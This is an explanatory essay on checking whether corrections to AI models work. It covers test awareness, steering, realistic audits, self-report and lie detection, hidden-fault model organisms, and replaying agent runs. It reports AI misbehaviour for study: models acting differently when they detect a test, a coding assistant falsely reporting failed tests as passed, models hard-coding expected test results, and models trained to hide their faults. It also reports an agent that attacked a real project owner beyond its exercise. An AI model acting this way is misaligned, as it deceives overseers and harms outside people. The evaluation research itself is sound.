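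By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding no sabotage of safety research by the same model after three working days of testing. It also reported how often the model recognised the tests, and warned that the model might behave differently when the opportunity was real. Both responses are honest, but which is more useful depends on how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Apollo discarded good evidence if the effect is close to zero, but a clean result means little if the effect is large.

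### Does recognition change behaviour?

Researchers have tried to find out by steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen pattern in a model's internal activity while it writes. To build the pattern, they might record the model's activity on a prompt that describes a test and subtract its activity on one that describes an ordinary conversation. Subtracting this pattern during a test should make the model treat the test more like real use.

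In some models, misbehaviour then increases. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing one of four patterns moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests for blackmail, framing people for crimes and sabotaging research, even when the model mentioned testing far less. Flattery and deception of users also stayed near zero in separate tests.

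Changing the written reasoning gives weaker results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Amelie Knecht and others in which adding or removing statements about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. It also cites a contrary result from Schoen and others (2025), in which similar edits changed how often a model took covert actions.

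Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. Deleting "this looks like a test" from a model's reasoning may not stop it from recognising the test. Steering acts on the model's internal activations, but it may also change other things. The activation pattern for "test" may overlap with the one that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Suppressing it could then weaken refusals directly, regardless of whether the model recognises the test.

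Feng and colleagues tried to separate these effects in QwQ-32B, an open-weight model. They looked for neurons, single units in the model's calculations, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences. Then they held thousands of these neurons at their average activity on the other sentences. Holding 5,000 neurons almost eliminated mentions of testing, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests as they held more neurons.

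The missing statements about a test accounted for little of the drop in refusals. On questions where the model did not mention a test either before or after the change, holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues then repeated the experiment while preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal. Comparing the versions, they attributed 48% to 57% of the drop to that part and only 4% to 10% to the missing statements. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from weaker unspoken awareness or from other internal changes, so unspoken awareness accounts for at most that share.

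This fits the small effects that Knecht found, and it makes the steering results harder to interpret. Anthropic also steered with unrelated patterns as a control, which rules out a general effect of disturbing the model, but not an overlap with refusal. Anthropic suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users. A rise in misbehaviour under steering is therefore a warning, not an estimate of how the model behaves in real use. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns harmful requests, so it may not apply to a coding assistant's false reports.

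### Awareness that a model does not mention

If a model can act on a suspicion that it is being tested without writing it down, searching its reasoning will miss that suspicion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this awareness in the internal activity and the answers of six open-weight models. In every model, they could use internal activity to distinguish test questions from real users' prompts. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show it. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a randomly chosen pattern predicted this about as well. Test questions also differ from users' prompts in topic and style, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences.

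Rough estimates suggest that unspoken awareness is common in Claude models. Anthropic trained a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the model's internal activity in words, then applied it at 50 random points in each transcript of the blackmail test. A transcript counted as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test, and most transcripts did. However, if each description had a 2% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, 64% of transcripts would count as aware from false alarms alone. Steering lowered the measured rate substantially, so false alarms probably don't explain all of it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a similar analysis found unspoken suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

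Checking such estimates requires knowing when a model has really recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism that marks its answers when it believes it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section symbol (§) to their answers in that situation. Further training taught the model to keep the symbol, and any mention of tests, out of its reasoning.

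When its instructions stated that it belonged to this family, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to a multiple-choice knowledge test. On a set of harmful requests, it added the symbol in only 5.0% of cases, but the rate rose to 94.3% when the instructions also described the session as an evaluation. When the instructions stated that the session was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set of questions checked. The symbol therefore tracks whether the model classifies the session as a test, at least in chat-style tasks. In tasks where the model used tools, the symbol rarely appeared even when the instructions mentioned an evaluation.

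Donnelly and colleagues then used three families of methods to try to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts. This was meant to be an easy case, with conspicuous cues and a model whose answers reveal its belief. The study covers only one model, but its result is a good reason not to treat a weak internal signal of test awareness as proof that a corrected model mistook its test for real work.

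### Making tests look like work

The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the model write a new version of the next reply. All three measures of test awareness were then within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. OpenAI uses the same method to forecast how a new model will behave after release.

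Agents are harder to test this way because they read files and run commands, and it is risky to let an untested model do that on live systems. Another model can simulate the results of those commands, but they may look fake. In experiments with OpenAI's internal coding agent, a judge compared a real transcript with a simulated one and at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at that moment, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

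A realistic setting does not hide a test if the task itself looks suspicious. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to use as a test setting. On ordinary programming tasks, the models they checked could barely distinguish this setting from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still recognised it as a test, often remarking on the high stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly reports that open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was.

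This is a small problem for the coding assistant, because a developer can take jobs with failed tests from real use. Opportunities to sabotage a laboratory are rare in real use but common in tests, so a capable model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it saw one. Souly and colleagues note that this suspicion would matter less if the same tasks were as common in real use as in tests, because the model would then be suspicious in real use too.

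A model can also help make its own tests more convincing. Ahlqvist and colleagues modified Petri, the automated auditor that Chen and colleagues used for their final check. Before each step of an audit, a copy of the model under test criticised the auditor's proposed message, the auditor revised it, and the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. The model then compared the finished audits with real transcripts and judged which looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 chose it 6% of the time, up from 1%. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the same model chose the messages and judged the result. In coding tasks, placing the model in real agent software also helped, and combining this with the revised messages worked best.

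In the more realistic audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more. It often went along with harm buried in routine work, whereas it had refused in the ordinary audits, where the harm was obvious. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, because the realistic audits no longer contained the blunt provocations that had led it to take drastic action. The revised audits also drifted away from the behaviour they were meant to examine, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. When the researchers instead used about the same amount of computing for longer audits with more attempts, they found more misbehaviour, but the audits were less realistic. A developer should therefore confirm that a more realistic test still gives the model a chance to show the fault.

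None of these methods hides a test from a model as reliably as a dummy pill hides a treatment from a patient, and AI evaluations compare less well with human trials on blinding the subject than on blinding the graders. Developers do have one advantage over people who run human trials. If a model recognises a test, they can give it the same task again in a more convincing form, and it will have no memory of the first attempt.

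### Measuring recognition and reporting it

A developer can use that advantage to check a correction by writing an ordinary and a more realistic version of each test and giving both to the original and corrected copies of the model. If the correction works equally well in both versions, there is less reason to think it depends on the model recognising a test. If the improvement is smaller in the more realistic version, some of it probably depends on that recognition.

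Next, the developer counts how often each copy mentions a test without prompting, in its reasoning or its answer, and has people check a sample of what the monitor flags. Auditors like Petri can rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try something else, so the last attempt alone may hide the suspicion. Souly and colleagues therefore report the last attempt, all attempts and the average separately. The developer also counts mentions in real conversations, which requires a large sample. At the rate Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT, 1,000 conversations would usually contain no mention, and the developer would need about 56,000 to expect ten.

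To measure recognition, the developer gives a fresh copy of each model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, in random order, and asks which is the test. Asking about single transcripts, including real ones, is also worthwhile because it shows how often the model mistakes real use for a test. Because asking prompts the model to consider whether a transcript is a test, Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the answers as close to an upper limit on awareness and unprompted mentions of testing as a lower limit. The lower limit is useful only if nobody has trained the model to stop mentioning tests, since that training would make the mentions less informative, as Google's accidental penalty did to its model's reasoning.

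These figures belong beside the main result. For the coding assistant, an invented report might look like this:

| | Original copy | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|
| False reports in ordinary tests | 12% | 0.4% |
| False reports in realistic tests | 12% | 5% |
| Realistic tests in which the copy mentions a test | 4% | 1% |
| Realistic tests it can tell from real work (chance is 50%) | 71% | 84% |

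The correction removes 11.6 points of misreporting in the first row, which alone would suggest that the fault had almost gone, but only 7 points in the second, where the tests look more like work. The corrected copy also mentions tests less often while recognising them more easily, so a lack of mentions doesn't show that it mistook a test for work. Because it can still pick out most of the realistic tests, its misreporting rate at work could be higher than 5%, and the developer should present 5% as the best available measurement, not as a forecast. If the model could easily recognise even the realistic tests and no better ones were possible, the developer could report the results and, like Apollo, decline to say whether the correction worked.

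## Asking the corrected model about itself

The quickest way to find out whether the coding assistant still misreports failed tests is to ask it. Before the correction, it admitted doing this. If it now says it no longer does, the developer has an answer in seconds without opening a test log. Clinicians do much the same with questionnaires about mood, drinking or sleep, because they can't observe patients at home.

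### What people say and what they do

People's answers about themselves help predict their behaviour. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) cite a review by Paschal Sheeran of 422 studies and 82,107 people, in which intentions accounted for an average of 28% of the variance in later behaviour. That is a correlation of about 0.53, which is high for psychology.

The figure describes differences between people. For example, those who intend to exercise usually exercise more. It does not show what happens when a treatment changes someone's intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, about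 75% of treated people had stronger intentions than the average untreated person, but only about 64% scored higher on behaviour.

The gap may be narrower for some treatments. A later analysis of 123 programmes, *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions*, found an average effect on behaviour of 0.50. But Sheeran and Webb warn in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016) that manipulating a variable can have little effect on behaviour even when that variable predicts behaviour well. A correction is a manipulation, so a questionnaire that predicted the behaviour of uncorrected models could still give wrong predictions for a corrected one.

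### How well models describe themselves

Even before a correction, models' answers about themselves are less informative than people's. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies for the same traits.

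The models described themselves very consistently, but not accurately. Across five traits, the average correlation between their self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09. The correlation for caution was −0.14, even though raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, but with only 25 models, the true correlation could plausibly be zero.

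Questions about one specific behaviour predict it better, at least under some conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in particular tasks and then gave them the tasks. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was 0.47 when the question and the task were in the same conversation, about as high as in people, but −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. The models' stated intentions stayed fairly consistent but their behaviour did not, which suggests that in the shared conversation they had been following their earlier answers. For a task about honest expressions of confidence, separating the conversations only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.53.

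A developer should therefore interview the model and test it in separate conversations, because the interview may temporarily improve the behaviour being tested. Even then, the model's answers can be misleading. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), the more strongly some models agreed with a statement, the less their behaviour in realistic scenarios matched it.

### Scales that catch faking

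One way psychologists guard against false answers is a validity scale, a group of questions designed to expose faking. A typical item is "I have never been angry with a friend." Almost everyone has, so a person who agrees with many such statements is probably trying to look good. Other items name things that do not exist, such as "choraline", to catch people who claim to know everything.

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes giving both kinds of scale to one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model got a perfect score on the invented words twice, so the researchers dropped that scale. On the other scale, it scored higher than the average man on managing other people's impressions and lower on deceiving itself. They compared it with men because it usually chose to be male when asked to pretend to be a person.

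Validity scales transfer badly to AI models. A high score is suspicious only because researchers know how honest people usually answer, and a model that claims never to have been angry with a friend may be right.

Developers could replace the human norms with answers from model organisms, some of which hide a known fault while others have none. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) takes a similar approach. After a suspected lie, the questioner asks a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and a simple statistical model weighs the answers. One question is "Does it feel bad to say things that aren't true?", and a "yes" counts as evidence of honesty. But such norms apply only to models that resemble the ones used to build them, and a correction may also change how a model answers these questions.

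### Asking someone who knows the subject

A clinician who doubts a patient's account can ask a spouse or colleague, who has seen the patient tired, angry or off guard. Contreras notes that people and those who know them agree most about traits that are easy to observe and carry little praise or blame. An informant is therefore a better check on how much someone talks than on how honest they are.

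Another copy of the corrected assistant is not an independent informant, because it has the same weights and no memory of watching the first copy work. Asking its opinion amounts to repeating the self-report. Different models with a common origin can also share mistakes. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), six models fine-tuned from the same original rated one another's replies. All six tended to overestimate the harm in harmless replies and underestimate it in harmful ones, although this could partly be regression to the mean.

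Models from other companies may not be independent judges either. Contreras measured responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people, even though no judge rated its own company's models. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If the difference is real, AI judges' ratings overlap with models' self-descriptions in ways that people's ratings don't, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

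Users are more like a patient's spouse or colleague. They have seen the assistant do real work, and the developer can check their complaints against the logs.

### The pretend lie detector

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a method called the bogus pipeline. Researchers attach people to an impressive but fake machine and convince them that it can detect their true attitudes, for example by having it display answers the researchers already know. People who believe the machine works tend to admit more unflattering attitudes.

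The equivalent for AI would be to tell a model that a tool is reading its internal activity and will expose any false answer. This can work only if the model treats the claim as true. It may not, because its training text includes descriptions of such tricks and the claim is an obvious sign of a test. The developer can, however, try a hundred versions of the bluff on fresh copies of the model. A model might also report a fault it doesn't have, because the question implies that the tool has found one.

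A real lie detector would make the bluff unnecessary, but current ones are unreliable on models that hide their beliefs, where they are needed most. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares four detectors on 31 open-weight models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. On 13 model organisms trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector based on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. One that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Training a model against any of these detectors could also teach it to evade them.

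Removing a model's reason to lie may work better than threatening it. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), instructions pressured models into lying, and a follow-up question then invited them to step out of that role. Their answers about whether they had lied agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of clear cases. However, that pressure came from the prompt, so a questioner could cancel it. If a correction trains a model to deny a fault, the pressure is in the weights, and a follow-up question may not remove it.

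### When the answers and the behaviour change separately

A therapist can influence how patients describe themselves but can't edit their answers. Fine-tuning comes close to editing a model's answers. If the training examples include the sentence "I always report failed tests honestly", the model becomes more likely to write that sentence, whether or not its reports become more honest.

A model's self-description can also differ from its behavior when nobody trains the self-description. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then corrected each model with right answers or secure code. None of the training data described the model.

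At each stage, they gave the models 320 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, sampled ten replies to each and scored the worst. They also asked the models in four ways whether they were harmless or harmful: as a choice between two words, as a number, as a rating of statements, and indirectly, by telling them that harmless agents answer in one language and harmful agents in another. Both measures in the table run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

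| Model and faulty training | Measured harm, before and after correction | Self-rated harm, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 0.80, then 0.18 | 0.64, then 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, wrong trivia | 0.60, then 0.52 | 0.59, then 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, wrong trivia | 0.73, then 0.60 | 0.63, then 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 0.41, then 0.17 | 0.59, then 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, insecure code | 0.56, then 0.32 | 0.24, then 0.31 |
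| GPT-4.1 nano, insecure code | 0.21, then 0.23 | 0.27, then 0.31 |

The questionnaire worked well as a warning that something had gone wrong. The original models scored at most 0.08 on either measure, so every misaligned model correctly rated itself as more harmful than its original. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harm was 0.79.

The self-ratings were much less accurate for the corrections. For the nano model trained on wrong trivia, self-rated harm fell by almost three-quarters, but measured harm fell by less than a fifth. For the mini model trained on insecure code, behaviour improved while the self-rating got slightly worse. The two scales are not directly comparable, because a model can score high on measured harm when only one reply in ten is bad. Still, anyone relying on the self-ratings would have misjudged several of these corrections.

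Vaugrante and colleagues recommend self-reports only as a supplement to behavioural tests. The size of the effect depended on how they asked the models, and a model with a reason to hide its faults might answer differently. They also can't tell whether the models had any access to their own tendencies or had learned to play a villainous character that calls itself harmful. The study covered only three related models and two kinds of faulty data.

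Weckauff and colleagues found that some misaligned models describe themselves as well-behaved. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled a well-behaved AI or a harmful one. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice always chose the well-behaved one, although at least one in ten of their replies was harmful on 65% to 97% of the test questions. The same division appeared, less sharply, in Llama 3.1 70B. Each result comes from a single training seed, so the models might divide differently in another run.

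When asked to rate how misaligned they were, even the models that chose the good description gave themselves 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original. The rating question therefore partly detected a change that asking them to choose a description had missed.

Deliberate training can widen the gap between what a model says about itself and what it does. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden faults. One fault is writing the expected test results into code and presenting this as a complete solution. The models often disclosed their faults when asked. The researchers then had another model remove the disclosures from these answers, and trained the faulty models on the edited versions. Disclosures became much rarer, but every model still showed its fault more than the model it was built from.

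A small experiment with Llama 3 8B attempted something similar with questions about identity. One model was trained on 250 examples of insecure code and 250 self-report questions with safe-sounding answers, each marked with a tag that identified it as an evaluation. An AI judge rated its first answers to new questions slightly less evasive than those of a control model trained only on secure code (17.5 against 20.1, where higher means more evasive). After several follow-up questions, such as what assumption it was not questioning, its score rose to 38.1, the highest of any model in the experiment, and then dropped.

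This is weak evidence that persistent questioning exposes concealment. The model scored 70.9 out of 100 for harmful code, slightly below the control's 72.8, so it is unclear how much harmful behaviour there was to conceal. In an earlier attempt, training a misaligned model on safe-sounding self-descriptions alone also made its behaviour safer, so changing how a model describes itself can sometimes change its behaviour.

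### Why an admission is worth more than a denial

The case for interviewing models anyway is that an admission is stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose a developer thinks a fault is equally likely to be present or absent. Suppose also that a faulty model admits the fault in 30% of interviews and a sound one wrongly admits it in 2%. An admission then raises the probability of a fault from 50% to 94% (0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02)), while a denial lowers it only to 42% (0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.98)).

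Suppose that training has made admissions rare, so that the faulty model admits the fault in 1% of interviews and the sound one in 0.1%. An admission still raises the probability of a fault from 50% to 91%, but a denial lowers it only to 49.8%. The developer can find these admissions by asking the same question thousands of times, in any wording or language. In 1,000 interviews, the faulty model would admit the fault about ten times.

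Extra training can also make admissions more common. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes such copies describe their habits when asked. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models described their hidden fault correctly at least once.

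Two of the faults came from models that had never reported them when asked directly, including one that wrote expected test results into its code. With the adapter, the models reported these faults in 22% and 26% of answers. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the model used to train the adapter already had the fault. This matters for corrections because the fault being corrected may have been in the model from the start.

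False admissions limit the method. With another version of the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests admitted to something of the kind in 33.0% of answers, but similar models without that fault did so in 15.8%. If the developer had put the chance of this fault at 10%, one such admission would raise that estimate to only about 19%. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models' internal activity towards honesty, the models also often confessed to faults they did not have.

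Questionnaires are therefore weaker evidence of success for a corrected model than for a treated patient, but they take little effort to run and can reveal faults that other tests missed.

### Interviewing the coding assistant

The developer should put the same questions to the original assistant, the corrected copy and the copy with neutral training, each time in a new conversation. Some can be direct, such as "Do you ever report that tests passed when they failed?" The developer can also ask what the assistant would write if a user had to release the software that night, or show it a true report and a false one and ask which it would be more likely to produce.

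If the corrected copy answers that it still misreports failures before a release, the developer has reason to test it on jobs with deadlines, but not yet to conclude that the correction failed. The copy may be describing its behaviour before the correction, because training on honest reports may not change how it describes itself. If the logs show 60 false reports in 300 jobs with deadlines, the fault is still there. If they show none, the rate in jobs of that kind is probably below 1%, and the answer was probably false or too vague to identify the right conditions.

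If the corrected model denies the fault that the original assistant admitted, the denial shows only that the correction changed what the model says about itself. The developer has to check the logs to find out whether the model's reports have changed. If the training examples included statements about the assistant's honesty, its denials may only repeat them, so the developer should disclose those examples alongside the interview results.

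The answers may also be mixed. Suppose the corrected copy always denies the fault when asked directly, but picks the false report as its own in 30% of the pairs that mention a deadline and in 2% of the others. The developer should not average these results into a single honesty score, because the difference points to a condition worth testing. If the neutral copy's choices show the same difference, the wording of the pairs may be responsible. If only the corrected copy's choices show it, the developer should next check jobs with deadlines against the logs.

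If that check confirms the fault, the next round of training should not try to change the interview answers. Training the assistant to stop admitting the fault would remove the clue that helped the developer find it.

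## Replaying the same moment with one thing changed

Even if the developer finds in the logs that the coding assistant misreports more failures before a release, the deadline may not be the cause. Jobs with deadlines may also be longer, or come from users who never open the test log. To find the cause, the developer has to replay one failure with one detail changed and see whether the assistant still misreports it. Researchers who study people also like to observe the same person under two conditions, but they can't return that person to the moment before the first condition began.

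### One patient, both treatments

In a crossover trial, each patient takes both treatments in turn. In a trial of a sleeping pill, for example, researchers randomly assign each patient to take the real pill in the first month and a placebo in the second, or the reverse. They then compare each patient's two months, so lasting differences between patients, such as age, don't bias the comparison.

For the same precision, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 times as many patients as a trial with two separate groups, where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two results. That is half as many when ρ is zero, and *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that the number usually falls further because results from one person vary less than results from different people. With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial with 40 patients is as precise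 as a two-group trial with 200.

A single-patient trial, or N-of-1 trial, switches one person between treatments several times. The protocol in *Therapeutic efficacy and immunoregulatory effect of Qiangji Jianli Capsule* is for patients with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Each patient takes the capsule for four weeks and a placebo for four weeks, in random order, and does this three times. With a week off between periods, the three comparisons take 29 weeks.

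Psychologists do something similar when they withdraw a treatment and then restore it. A teacher might praise a noisy pupil for working quietly, stop for two weeks and start again. If the pupil gets quieter each time the praise starts and noisier each time it stops, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* places medical single-patient trials in the same family of designs.

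All of these designs suffer from carry-over, where one treatment is still having an effect when the next one starts. The usual remedy is a washout period, a break long enough for the first treatment to wear off. But a break lengthens the trial, and leaving a patient untreated may be unsafe. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* describes an alternative, which is to ignore the first measurements after each switch, but this depends on an untestable assumption about how long carry-over lasts. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* found no washout period in 25% of the trials it reviewed.

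Practice effects are a separate problem. Someone who takes the same memory test twice usually does better the second time, even after a week's break. Randomising the order spreads this advantage over both treatments but doesn't remove it.

Some treatments never wear off. *Best Practices for Microbiome Study Design in Companion Animal Research* gives the example of clearing an animal of parasites, after which a control treatment has nothing left to act on. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossover trials only for stable conditions and for treatments that work quickly and fade soon after they stop. An AI correction made by retraining doesn't fade when the retraining stops. If a developer had only one copy of the model and no saved checkpoint, a crossover trial would be the wrong way to test the correction.

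### Going back instead of waiting

A developer who saves a checkpoint before a correction still has the original model afterward. Each new attempt starts with no trace of the last one, so the developer doesn't need a washout period or a way to balance practice effects. This makes within-subject comparisons much stronger for models than for people. If the system keeps a memory, earlier attempts can affect later ones, but the developer can usually restore the memory to its earlier state instead of waiting.

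Without a restart, carry-over can be severe, because the model still sees everything earlier in the conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment in which models played 80 rounds of a game that rewards cooperation. Replacing most of the record with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. A developer who hid the test log, showed it and hid it again within one conversation would have the same problem as a doctor who switched a patient's pills without a break.

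An agent also leaves changes in the files it works on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a comparison in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they started from code they had already changed. Restoring the conversation but not the files would therefore mix the effect of the changed detail with the effect of the agent's earlier mistakes.

Even a careful copy can omit something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model so that nothing else would vary. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always matched one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were byte-for-byte identical, but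 they did not record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, all the differences disappeared.

Agreement between copies is therefore not enough, and the developer also has to check at least one unedited copy against the original run. How close the match must be depends on the claim. The developer needs an exact replay to argue that this particular run would have ended differently. To compare how often two versions lead to a false report, the restored copies only need to behave like the original on average. This weaker standard is useful for models that run on another company's servers, which often can't be replayed exactly.

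### One fact and a thousand continuations

For the coding assistant, the developer might choose a job in which the assistant told a user that the tests had passed when they had failed. The developer saves the weights, the conversation, the files, the running programs and any notes as they were just after the log of the failed tests arrived and before the assistant began its report.

In the original job, the user could not open the log and had to rely on the assistant's report. The developer prepares a second version, changing only one sentence of the instructions to state that the log appears beside the chat. The assistant continues 500 times from each version, and a script compares every report with the log.

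Suppose that the assistant makes 90 false reports in 500 replays when the user can't see the log, and 30 in 500 when the user can. The rates are 18% and 6%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 500 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500), or about 2.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 16 points. In this job, being easy to catch makes the assistant considerably less likely to make a false report.

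One continuation of each version would have shown very little, because the assistant is honest 82% of the time even with the log hidden, so a single pair would most likely have contained two honest reports. Anthropic found an example of this problem in September 2026, when it examined incidents in which its models had attacked real companies during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. One model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, which looked like good judgement. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the runs.

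Matching two runs step by step doesn't work either, because they soon diverge. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and let the agent continue. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. The developer should therefore compare how often the original and altered runs end in a false report.

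The edit needs a control too, since any added sentence might change the result. The developer could add an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the version with the hidden log, perhaps about the colours in the user's editor. In Anthropic's replays, inserting a neutral statement into the model's reasoning raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, though chance may explain part of the increase. Inserting a statement that the target was real raised it to 100%, far more than the neutral text could explain. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control when it replaces one of an agent's actions, replaying the original action through the same process and comparing the two sets of outcomes.

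Changing one fact at a time can rule out a plausible cause. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In replays from that incident, it engaged with the company's system in about 69% of runs. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was 67%. The model already treated the company as real, so more evidence of that made little difference. Permission did affect its behavior, since a notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%.

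### Sixteen edits and an instruction

The most detailed use of this method so far concerns Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to selected organisations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on cybersecurity exercises that required them to find hidden text on a practice network. AISI reported that agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 got stuck and turned to an open-source software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise. It submitted harmful code to the project and used invented identities to press the owner to accept it, but the attempt failed.

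During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. If so, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, which the institute published in October.

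Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software running it periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted its harmful code. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then prepared 16 further edits. Some added statements that the project's owner was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence of a simulation.

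The researchers tested nine versions, with 0 to 16 edits in steps of two, and averaged the results over different selections of edits. The model continued from each version 25 times, for up to 50 turns each time. Another program simulated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the owner. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the owner and the limits of the exercise.

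The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that continuing the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 observed runs. The true rate of stopping could still be as high as 11%, but is probably not higher.

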